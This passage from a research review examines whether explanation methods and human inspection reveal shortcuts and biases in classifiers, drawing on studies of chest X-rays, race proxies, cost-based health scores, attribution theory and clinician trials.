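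More surprisingly, the classifier could detect the flaw from heatmaps of pictures that did not contain it. For three-dimensional shapes from classes that had never carried the flaw, it was still right at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person. For flat shapes, it was right only 59% to 69% of the time.

This result gives only limited support to inspection, because the classifier was trained on networks with the same planted flaw. An auditor who had 70 such networks would already know about the flaw. The flawed and normal networks were also trained on different images, so the classifier may have detected a side effect of that training instead of the reliance on the planted feature. A better test would train the classifier on networks that rely on stripes and check whether it can recognise one that relies on a square. The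 findings are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues if heatmaps contain traces of a flaw that a classifier can detect but people cannot.

### Different methods on the same chest X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues tested only gradient-based heatmaps. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, compared a wider range of methods on networks that diagnosed an enlarged heart from chest X-rays. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. The flaw appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images in both the training and test data. The AUC increased with this share and came close to 1 when every positive image had the flaw, so the most flawed networks got the best test scores.

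For each explanation, the researchers calculated

confounder sensitivity = (altered pixels among the 10% most highlighted) / (all altered pixels).

This measure should be near 0 for a network trained without the flaw and rise as a network relies more on the flaw. The researchers also checked whether the explanation changed when they added or removed the flaw. For both measures, they used only images whose diagnosis changed with the flaw, up to 100 at a time.

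SHAP did best of the five post hoc methods. It was extremely good at finding the tag but did poorly on the lines, probably because it works with patches of pixels and a patch can easily cover a small tag. Guided backpropagation had about the same sensitivity whether or not the network relied on the flaw. This fits the hand X-ray results, where it matched the tag most closely but also raised the most false alarms, so an auditor who saw only its successes would think it was the best method.

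Attri-Net, a network with a built-in explanation, had the best overall balance. It maps how an X-ray would have to change to look free of the disease, and a logistic regression makes the diagnosis from that map. Only Attri-Net highlighted the bright lines in a way that people could recognise. Sun and colleagues take this as support for Rudin's argument for readable models. But Sun and Baumgartner had helped develop Attri-Net, so an independent comparison would be useful.

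The researchers conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify reliance on a spurious signal. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the sensitivity formula uses the flaw's known position and they did not test whether people would notice the flaw. They also scored only images on which the flaw changed the diagnosis, while a real inspector would see many on which it did not.

*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses the problem of choosing an image. It explains the whole model at once by combining the average map for each disease with the weights of the logistic regression. The paper reports that these explanations revealed shortcuts planted in chest X-rays.

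### When the inspected image lacks the flaw

A network that has learned to recognise a class by a coloured patch may misclassify an image because the patch is missing. A heatmap of that image cannot highlight the missing patch, but a heatmap of the training images might. Bacha and George report that their method, which draws heatmaps on training images, exposed patch-based shortcuts that conventional attribution methods had not revealed.

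Bacha and George first checked the idea on a small regression with a known answer. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but every training case but one has x₂ = 0, and that one has x₁ = 0. For a new case with x₁ = 0, the whole prediction comes from that training case's x₂. An influence ranking identifies the training case, and their calculation also identifies the input. For image networks, where no such formula exists, they checked the heatmaps by masking parts of the training images and retraining.

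With this method, an inspector does not need to find a test image with the patch, but must still look at the highlighted training images and realise that the patch is irrelevant to the task.

### Can clustering find rare exceptions?

SpRAy, the method that groups similar heatmaps, is supposed to help when nobody knows what to look for. Delzer and Bender tested it on nine datasets. Eight of these, with 1,000 images each, had a correlation that they had created or strengthened, and the ninth had a natural correlation. In the symmetric versions, 490 of the 500 images in each class followed the correlation and 10 broke it. In the asymmetric versions, the correlation affected only one class.

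The flaws were often severe. One network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, and the brightness of the background usually predicted the answer. The network correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images, which had the same correlation, but only 51.1% of the images in a balanced test set.

SpRAy separated the images almost perfectly by background brightness, but did worse on more complicated features:

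| Task | Misleading feature | Quality of the groups found with SpRAy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | Almost perfect in both versions |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | Usable in one version, but very inaccurate for rare cases |
| Cancer in tissue images | Colour cast from the hospital | Usable in one version |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63% to 97% correct, depending on the group |
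| Blond hair or not | Gender | Not usable in either version |

In the smiling task, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to look for the 10 unsmiling faces that had a strong watermark. They picked out 30 unsmiling faces, but only 6 of them had a strong one. This is disappointing because SpRAy became known for finding a source tag on pictures of horses. One difference is that the horse tag was either present or absent, whereas every face had a watermark and only its strength varied.

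The failure on gender may have another cause. The hair-colour networks still classified about 40% of the images correctly in the group where the gender cue misled them most, compared with 2% for the symmetric squares network. They probably relied less on gender, so there was less for SpRAy to detect in their heatmaps.

SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by features the researchers had not planned. In the tissue images it found a black bar that appeared only on healthy samples, and in the portraits it found the background colour. Delzer and Bender could not score these groups because they had no correct labels for them. But either feature could be a real discovery for an auditor, so counting these groups as failures understates what the method can do. The groups also show how one conspicuous artefact can draw attention away from another.

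Even the successful searches depended heavily on the researchers. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so they usually tried many settings and network layers, then drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also knew which feature they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could repeat the results.

### Proposing a shortcut and then testing it

Newer methods automate more of the search and add a causal test. *UNMASK* does this for text classifiers in four steps:

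1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short computer test, such as whether a sentence contains "never".
2. The program runs these tests on the training data and keeps the patterns that are clearly associated with a label. Each association has to hold up in a second part of the data.
3. It looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier gives them the associated label unusually often.
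4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks the meaning.

The program then calculates the average of

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

A clearly negative average means that removing the pattern lowered the classifier's confidence in the associated label, so *UNMASK* counts the pattern as a shortcut.

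The main test used classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times higher when "never" appears. The method confirmed nine of ten patterns for one language model, BERT, and six for another, RoBERTa. The patterns included two already documented shortcuts, which rely on negation words and on the number of words the two sentences share. RoBERTa did not use some of the contradiction patterns that BERT relied on, although both learned from the same data.

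On a sentiment task, *UNMASK* found correlations in the data but none that the classifier used. Retraining the classifier to ignore them did not help, which supports this finding. Retraining the sentence classifiers on groups balanced by their confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on a test set designed to make such shortcuts fail.

Researchers had documented these flaws, not planted them, and the language model that proposed them may have learned about them from published papers. Finding an invented flaw would be a harder test. By default, the rewriting step also removes several patterns from a text at once, so one pattern's effect may be attributed to another.

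*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a similar search in notes about chest X-rays. The search found that the phrase "chest examination" was linked to the label "no finding", because notes on healthy patients often mention examinations that showed nothing wrong. The researchers then added the phrase to every note, which should not change any correct label. The classifier recognised 2.1% more of the notes labelled "no finding" and 2.2% fewer of the others. It also labelled as "no finding" a sentence saying that the chest examination found signs of disease. The average effect is small, but it is direct evidence that the phrase influenced the predictions.

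Images are harder to search this way, because a short program can't easily recognise or remove a watermark. *UNMASK* cites two image methods. One finds directions inside a network, but people can't readily interpret those directions. The other compares accuracy on images with and without a feature, but does not change the feature.

Delzer and Bender also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters an image so that the network switches its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the network switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" when only the watermark gets stronger, it must be using the watermark. The method adds such images to the training data with their original labels and retrains the network.

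This method needs no labels for the misleading feature, and it gave the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets. For smiling faces in the symmetric version, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. It also improved both hair-colour networks, for which SpRAy had produced no usable groups, but it did not help on one version of the tissue images. The improvements suggest that the altered images often showed the right flaw. However, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. A real expert might be slower or less consistent, and could miss a subtle change of colour.

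### Results by type of flaw

In this table, "known" means that the inspector suspected the flaw beforehand.

| Known? | Type of flaw | In the inspected case? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Visible tag or stripe | Yes | Heatmaps, TCAV and influence rankings responded, but heatmaps also marked tags that the network ignored |
| Yes | Bright lines | Yes | SHAP struggled, and only Attri-Net showed them recognisably |
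| Yes | Blurred background | Yes | Heatmaps and TCAV mostly missed it, but influence rankings responded |
| No | Tag, stripe or blur | No | Heatmaps and medical concepts gave no clear warning |
| No, but a classifier had learned from networks with the same flaw | Square, stripe or noise on toy images | No | The classifier recognised flawed networks from heatmaps, almost perfectly for three-dimensional shapes |
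| No | Patch in the training images | Not required | Heatmaps drawn on training images exposed it |
| No labels, but the researchers knew the flaw | Simple difference in brightness | In part of a large set | SpRAy separated the images almost perfectly |
| No labels, but the researchers knew the flaw | Watermark strength or gender | In part of a large set | SpRAy gave poor groups or none |
| No labels, but a teacher knew the correct answers | Watermark strength or gender | Not required | Retraining on counterfactual images improved accuracy |
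| No, but already documented | Word patterns in text | Yes | *UNMASK* proposed them and confirmed which ones the classifier used |

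## Why can an explanation miss a bias that is there?

The flaws that researchers planted were all in the images or texts, so a correct explanation could include them. A bias can also come from which people have a certain input value, or from the outcome that the developers chose to predict. In those cases, an explanation can describe the model's calculation accurately and still omit the bias.

### When race is not an input

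Suppose a risk score depends only on where people live. It gives 60 points to everyone in one district and 20 to everyone else. Of group A, 80% live in that district, compared with 20% of group B. The average scores are

group A: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52

group B: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28.

The attribution for race is correctly zero for every person, because the score does not use race as an input. If the groups are equally large, the average score is 40, so SHAP attributes +20 points to the district for each person who lives there and −20 for everyone else. Two neighbours from different groups get identical explanations. The gap between the groups appears only when someone averages the attributions by group, which gives +12 for A and −12 for B and requires a record of each person's race.

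The 24-point gap is not enough to show whether the score is unfair, because the district's residents may really be at higher risk. The same question arose with OxRec's neighbourhood score.

Medical proxies for race can be less obvious than a district. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the recorded race of intensive care patients from their heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. For 844 Black and 844 White patients matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, the best model had an AUC of 0.74. SHAP ranked oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the skin, as the most influential input. Earlier research had found that skin colour affects these readings, and a further test supported this explanation. The AUC was 0.72 with heart rate, breathing rate and the oximeter's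 readings, but 0.60 when the oxygen values came from a line in the patient's artery instead.

SHAP helped find a proxy here because the researchers had trained a model to predict race. If a model predicted deaths instead, SHAP might list oxygen saturation among the inputs that influenced the predictions, and few doctors would object.

### When the model predicts the wrong outcome

American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. Many choose these patients using commercial risk scores, and by industry estimates such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score at a large academic hospital, with data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its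 extra-help programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm's inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. These inputs look reasonable, and the developers had left race out. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. Northpointe had defended COMPAS with the same kind of evidence.

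Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure at the same score. The bias arose because the score predicted costs, and Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate cost forecast therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that spending was lower because poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured patients, and that mistrust and doctors' attitudes also play a part.

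To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers measured need by the number of chronic conditions, so another measure would give a different figure.

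They also trained three new models on the same kinds of inputs, again without race, and changed only the outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest:

| Outcome the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
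| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers had the algorithm predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell 84% to 7,758.

An attribution could not have identified this fault, because it divides a prediction among the inputs, and the choice of outcome is not an input. For a seriously ill patient, SHAP would presumably have listed past costs and diagnoses, which do predict future costs. Anyone who read the algorithm's documentation could have learned that it predicted costs. Finding out that predicting costs put Black patients at a disadvantage required data on patients' health and a comparison between groups.

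Doctors who saw the scores along with details of the patient's history corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### When people cannot see the signal

Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes networks that can. On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, their AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the hospital and the racial group.

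The researchers could not find out how the networks recognised race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patient's diagnoses with at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. Heatmaps did not help, because no region was consistently important. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.67 when the highlighted regions were covered, and in most cases a ninth of the image was almost as informative as the whole. They even recognised race in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. A heatmap shows where a signal is, so it explains little when the signal is almost everywhere. Heatmaps also mostly missed the planted blur, which covers a large area too.

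These networks had been trained to recognise race, whereas hospitals use networks that look for disease. An earlier version of the paper, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports an experiment on a network trained to detect disease. The researchers froze the network and trained only a new final layer to predict race from what it had computed, which gave an AUC of 0.86. They warned that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images would not be able to tell.

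Researchers disagree about whether diagnostic networks use race. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) ran a similar test with only frontal X-rays, one per patient, and a test set balanced by race and disease, and got an AUC of 0.64 for race. They also cite earlier work in which networks trained to diagnose disease carried about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs. If so, learning to diagnose added little information about race. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) say it remains unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

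Researchers also disagree about where the signal comes from. Gichoya and colleagues ruled out several explanations, but could test only characteristics they had measured. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that networks predicted race less accurately than age or sex and did worse at other institutions. It concluded that the networks probably inferred race from known differences between the patient groups. *RadDiff* (2026), a method that describes in words the differences between two sets of X-rays, compared images of White and Asian patients. It attributes the networks' ability to tell the two groups apart largely to non-biological factors.

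Developers may be able to remove part of such a signal. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped the images to the lungs, the AUC for race at a second hospital fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the AUC for disease stayed at about 0.74. The drop is small, but their networks carried little information about race even before cropping.

Comparing groups can reveal a disparity even if nobody understands the signal behind it. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups. But at one hospital, the share of healthy scans wrongly flagged differed significantly between groups in 107 models, by a median of 12 percentage points. At the other, it differed significantly in 54 models, by a median of 6 points. Such gaps occur when one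 group's scores are higher overall and everyone has the same cut-off. A heatmap of a single scan cannot show this shift in scores. However, the comparison doesn't show that the models use race, because the groups may differ in other ways.

### When many models predict equally well

Return to the score that depends on the district, and suppose that everyone who lives there attends the same clinic and nobody else does. The columns "district" and "clinic" are then identical, with a 1 for residents and a 0 for everyone else. For any number w, the formula

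score = 20 + w × district + (40 − w) × clinic

gives 60 points to residents and 20 to others. With w = 40, an attribution gives the district all the credit, and with w = 0 it gives the clinic all the credit. With w = −10, living in the district even appears to lower the score. Each explanation is correct for its own formula, and no accuracy test on these data can distinguish between the formulas. They differ only for people missing from the data, such as someone who moves away but keeps the same clinic. That person would score 20 if w = 40 and 60 if w = 0.

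Researchers call the set of models that predict about equally well the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the average error of model f, f* is the most accurate model and ε is the loss of accuracy that people are willing to accept, the set contains every f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε.

An auditor usually sees one member of this set. If the developer's training method happened to choose w = 0, the audit would find that the district has no effect. Retraining without the district column would seem to confirm this, because the predictions would not change, but they also would not change if the clinic column were removed instead. Real inputs are rarely identical, but the same problem can arise when they are not. Chang and colleagues' two models of reoffending had almost the same error, but only one showed a clear effect of race.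 An auditor can reduce the problem by examining many models from the set and reporting the range of weights for each input. That range describes what the data allow, but the people affected are still subject to the one model in use.

An explanation can also understate the importance of an input that affects the outcome through another input. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, smoking caused high blood pressure, which caused kidney disease. SHAP ranked smoking last of the four inputs because the model could get nearly all the information it needed from blood pressure. Similarly, if race affects people's income and income affects whether they repay a loan, a model with both inputs may give race little weight even though its predictions differ greatly by race.

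### When explanation methods disagree

Two methods can also give different explanations of the same model, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Suppose a model adds 40 points to a person's score if they live in the district or attend the clinic, and someone does both. One common method, occlusion, removes one input at a time and measures how much the score falls. Removing either input leaves the score unchanged because the other still adds the 40 points, so occlusion gives both inputs zero. Shapley values, with a baseline of someone who does neither, give each input 20 points. Both calculations are right, but an auditor who relied on occlusion would wrongly conclude that the district has no effect on the score.

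Disagreement can also come from how a method removes inputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the network classified it as healthy, although the tumour was still visible. Training images rarely contain black patches, and this network's predictions shifted towards "healthy" as more patches were covered. LIME and SHAP calculate their attributions from such altered images, so the numbers partly reflect the effect of the patches themselves. Similarly, if someone covers a hospital's mark with a black square, the prediction may change because of the square.

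Sridhar and colleagues correct the drift by adding a small linear adjustment to the network's outputs, trained so that predictions on masked images match those on the originals. On brain scans, this made the rankings from LIME and SHAP more accurate by a standard measure. The method takes much less computation than retraining the network, but each model needs its own adjustment.

### Attributions that follow the output

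An attribution may also highlight something that merely accompanies the model's answer. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this explanatory inversion. To test for it, they trained models on data without any useful shortcut and then added one only when generating explanations. The added feature was

x = ψ × M + noise,

where M is the model's output and ψ sets how closely the feature follows it. In an image task, for example, they put a bright pixel in the top left corner of every picture in one class. The model had never had a reason to learn the pixel, so a good explanation should ignore it. Several of the methods they tested, which included LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion, shifted their attributions towards it.

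The experiment does not quite prove that the explanations were wrong. Occlusion gives a pixel zero weight if covering it leaves the output unchanged. If it gave the bright pixel any weight, the pixel must have affected the network's output, even though the network had not learned to use it as a clue. The test may therefore partly measure the network's response to an unfamiliar image, as with the black patches on brain scans.

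Their remedy changes each input slightly several times without changing the prediction, and reduces the attributions that fluctuate most. It lowered their measure of inversion by a modest 1.8% on average on artificial data.

### What attributions provably cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies to both SHAP and integrated gradients. It concerns attribution methods with two properties:

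- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline cases.
- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output would respond if one input changed by a small amount, at most δ in either direction. For instance, does a pneumonia model react to the brightness of a hospital tag? In the three invented models below, brightness runs from 0 to 10, half of the baseline scans have a brightness of 0 and half have 10, and the scan in question has 5. The entries are predicted risks in per cent:

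| Model | At 0 | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | At 10 | Attribution at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores brightness | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Rises between 4 and 6 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Flat between 4 and 6 only | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The first two models have the same attribution, although only the second reacts to small changes around 5. The first and third behave identically around 5 but have different attributions. This happens because completeness makes the attribution depend on what the model does at 0 and 10, far from the case being explained.

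The theorem generalises this example. Let sensitivity be the probability that a user correctly detects a reaction, and specificity the probability that the user correctly reports that there is none, each for the model on which the user does worst. For any rule that relies only on the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof assumes that the input can vary around its present value, with some baseline cases outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bends elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. The result does not apply, for example, if the user knows that the model is linear.

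The theorem only rules out a general guarantee, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on the kinds of networks people actually train, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if a feature affected the output, and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on the images.

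The image tests used single pixels, which rarely matter on their own. This may explain why SHAP did so badly in those tests but found the planted hospital tags in Sun and colleagues' X-rays. A tag is much larger than a pixel, and removing it changes the image more than the small adjustments in the pixel tests did.

In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude that no post hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They argue that fairness depends on what would happen if a person's protected attribute were different, which data cannot show without assumptions about cause and effect. A model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations misleading.

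Bilodeau and colleagues' own answer is to ask a narrower question and test it directly, by changing the feature many times and running the model on each version. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the user wants to detect any change of at least ε. With n random trials, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real reaction with a probability of at least

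1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for a watermark of ten pixels. That many trials is practical for a model that runs in milliseconds. But the tester has to suspect the watermark first and be able to alter it, and nobody yet knows how to alter only the signal of race in an X-ray.

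## Do people who see the explanations notice the flaw?

Even when an explanation highlights exactly the right pixels, the flaw goes undetected unless a person reads the explanation and recognises what is wrong. Auditors and bedside clinicians do this under very different conditions. Auditors search many cases for faults, often before anyone uses the model, while clinicians see one patient at a time, have little time, and want to get the diagnosis right.

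The article *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* separates engineers, who want explanations for debugging, from clinicians, who care whether the output is clinically relevant. As an example of what an auditor can find, it describes a model that researchers built to predict deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records, without first selecting the inputs. A closer look revealed that the model used a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient was about to die. The visit predicts death well until the pattern of religious visits changes.

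### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known evidence that people can spot a shortcut in an explanation comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

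They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without any. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures:

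| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change was large, but the flaw was easy to find. Snow is conspicuous, both mistakes pointed to it, and nearly half the students had suspected it before they saw any explanation. Also, no control group answered the questions twice without explanations, so part of the improvement may come from a second look. Like an auditor, the students saw several predictions together and had to judge whether the model would work in the real world.

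Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people with no training in machine learning, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers compared two versions of the classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The original was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on websites about the same subjects. The researchers trained the other version after removing many of the misleading words from the training posts, and it scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the websites. Anyone who went by test accuracy would therefore choose the worse classifier. The workers saw explanations of both versions for a handful of posts and were good at picking the better one. They did best when a program had chosen posts whose explanations together covered the most important words.

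An auditor rarely has a cleaned-up copy of the model for comparison. Workers in a further experiment saw only the worse classifier and marked words that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice. Each series of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work on average, and the classifier's accuracy on the websites rose considerably.

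These results are the best case for human inspection, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, whereas few people know which textures in an X-ray are irrelevant. Detection was much less reliable in Adebayo and colleagues' study of 200 participants, where only those who received both a warning and concept-test results rejected the flawed model.

### Clinicians working with a biased model

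The largest test on clinicians is a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in December 2023. The University of Michigan describes it in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause in each case.

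The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help and six with predictions from a model. The model was reasonably accurate for three of those six, but the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Another linked excess weight to heart failure, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted features that should not have mattered, such as low bone density or body fat.

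| Help the clinicians received | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (the table's figures differ slightly because of rounding), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore shows no clear benefit, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Within that interval, heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or made the loss slightly worse. The trial shows much more clearly that heatmaps did not make the biased models safe, because clinicians who had them were still 4.9 to 13.2 points less accurate than with no model.

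To catch the age bias from a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area lies outside the lungs, remember that bone density falls with age, and infer that the model is responding to age. Even then, the patient may really have pneumonia. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

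Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on bedside users, who see one case and want a diagnosis. Their result doesn't show whether an auditor would have missed the bias. An auditor with several hundred heatmaps, sorted by the patients' age, might well notice that the model focused on bones. The trial may also overestimate how well clinicians would do in practice, because the participants were answering a survey. In an accompanying editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera and co-authors warn that time pressure is likely to make such errors worse.

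### When people can see the whole model

Perhaps the clinicians would have done better with a model they could read directly instead of a heatmap. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model used either two or eight inputs, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always made the same prediction.

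People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they evidently understood it. The weights also show a flaw in the model, which adds the same amount for each bathroom however many bedrooms there are. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. Participants who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than those who could not.

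A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. Both experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People with no model estimated its price most accurately, and people who could see the model's weights estimated it least accurately. Similarly, people did worse with a wrong prediction from the biased X-ray models than with no prediction.

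The researchers ran the next two experiments to find out why. In the third, participants estimated every price before they knew about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants got a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The weights again made participants do worse when there was no message, but made no significant difference when there was one.

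Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment. They recommend flagging unusual cases automatically, asking users for their own judgement first, and perhaps hiding the weights until someone asks for them. Flagging only works for cases that look unusual. An 82-year-old with breathing trouble is an ordinary patient, so a warning about outliers would not have exposed Jabbour and colleagues' biased model.

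These participants were also more like bedside users than auditors, because they priced one apartment at a time and nobody asked them to look for faults in the model. The experiments therefore aren't evidence against auditing a model by reading it, which is how Caruana and colleagues found the odd results for chest pain and chronic lung disease.

### Bias through gender and bias through a university

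Recognising that a model is unfair may be harder than noticing a wrong price, especially if the model uses a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 laypeople to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers assigned each applicant a gender so that women were late more often. Some participants worked with a model that used gender. Others worked with one that instead used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

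In every set of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction. Goyal and colleagues measured the fairness of people's decisions by

parity = (share of women accepted) / (share of men accepted),

which is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, for the model's own predictions.

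The charts helped people recognise the unfairness when the model used gender, but had no significant effect on recognition when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women, so parity fell. Even those who could see the bias were more likely to go along with it. Participants' written comments suggest that the charts gave them reasons to agree with the model. One participant explained a decision about an applicant from a women's college by saying that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

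Accuracy rose as parity fell because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid late more often. Someone who cared only about predicting repayment would therefore consider the charts a success.

Participants then judged ten more applicants after learning that the model had failed a common legal test, under which one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Some in the university group also learned which colleges were associated with women. Among people who had both the charts and this information, parity and awareness of the unfairness both increased, but parity was no better than among people who had received neither. The disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm from the charts. Some participants were unmoved by it, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

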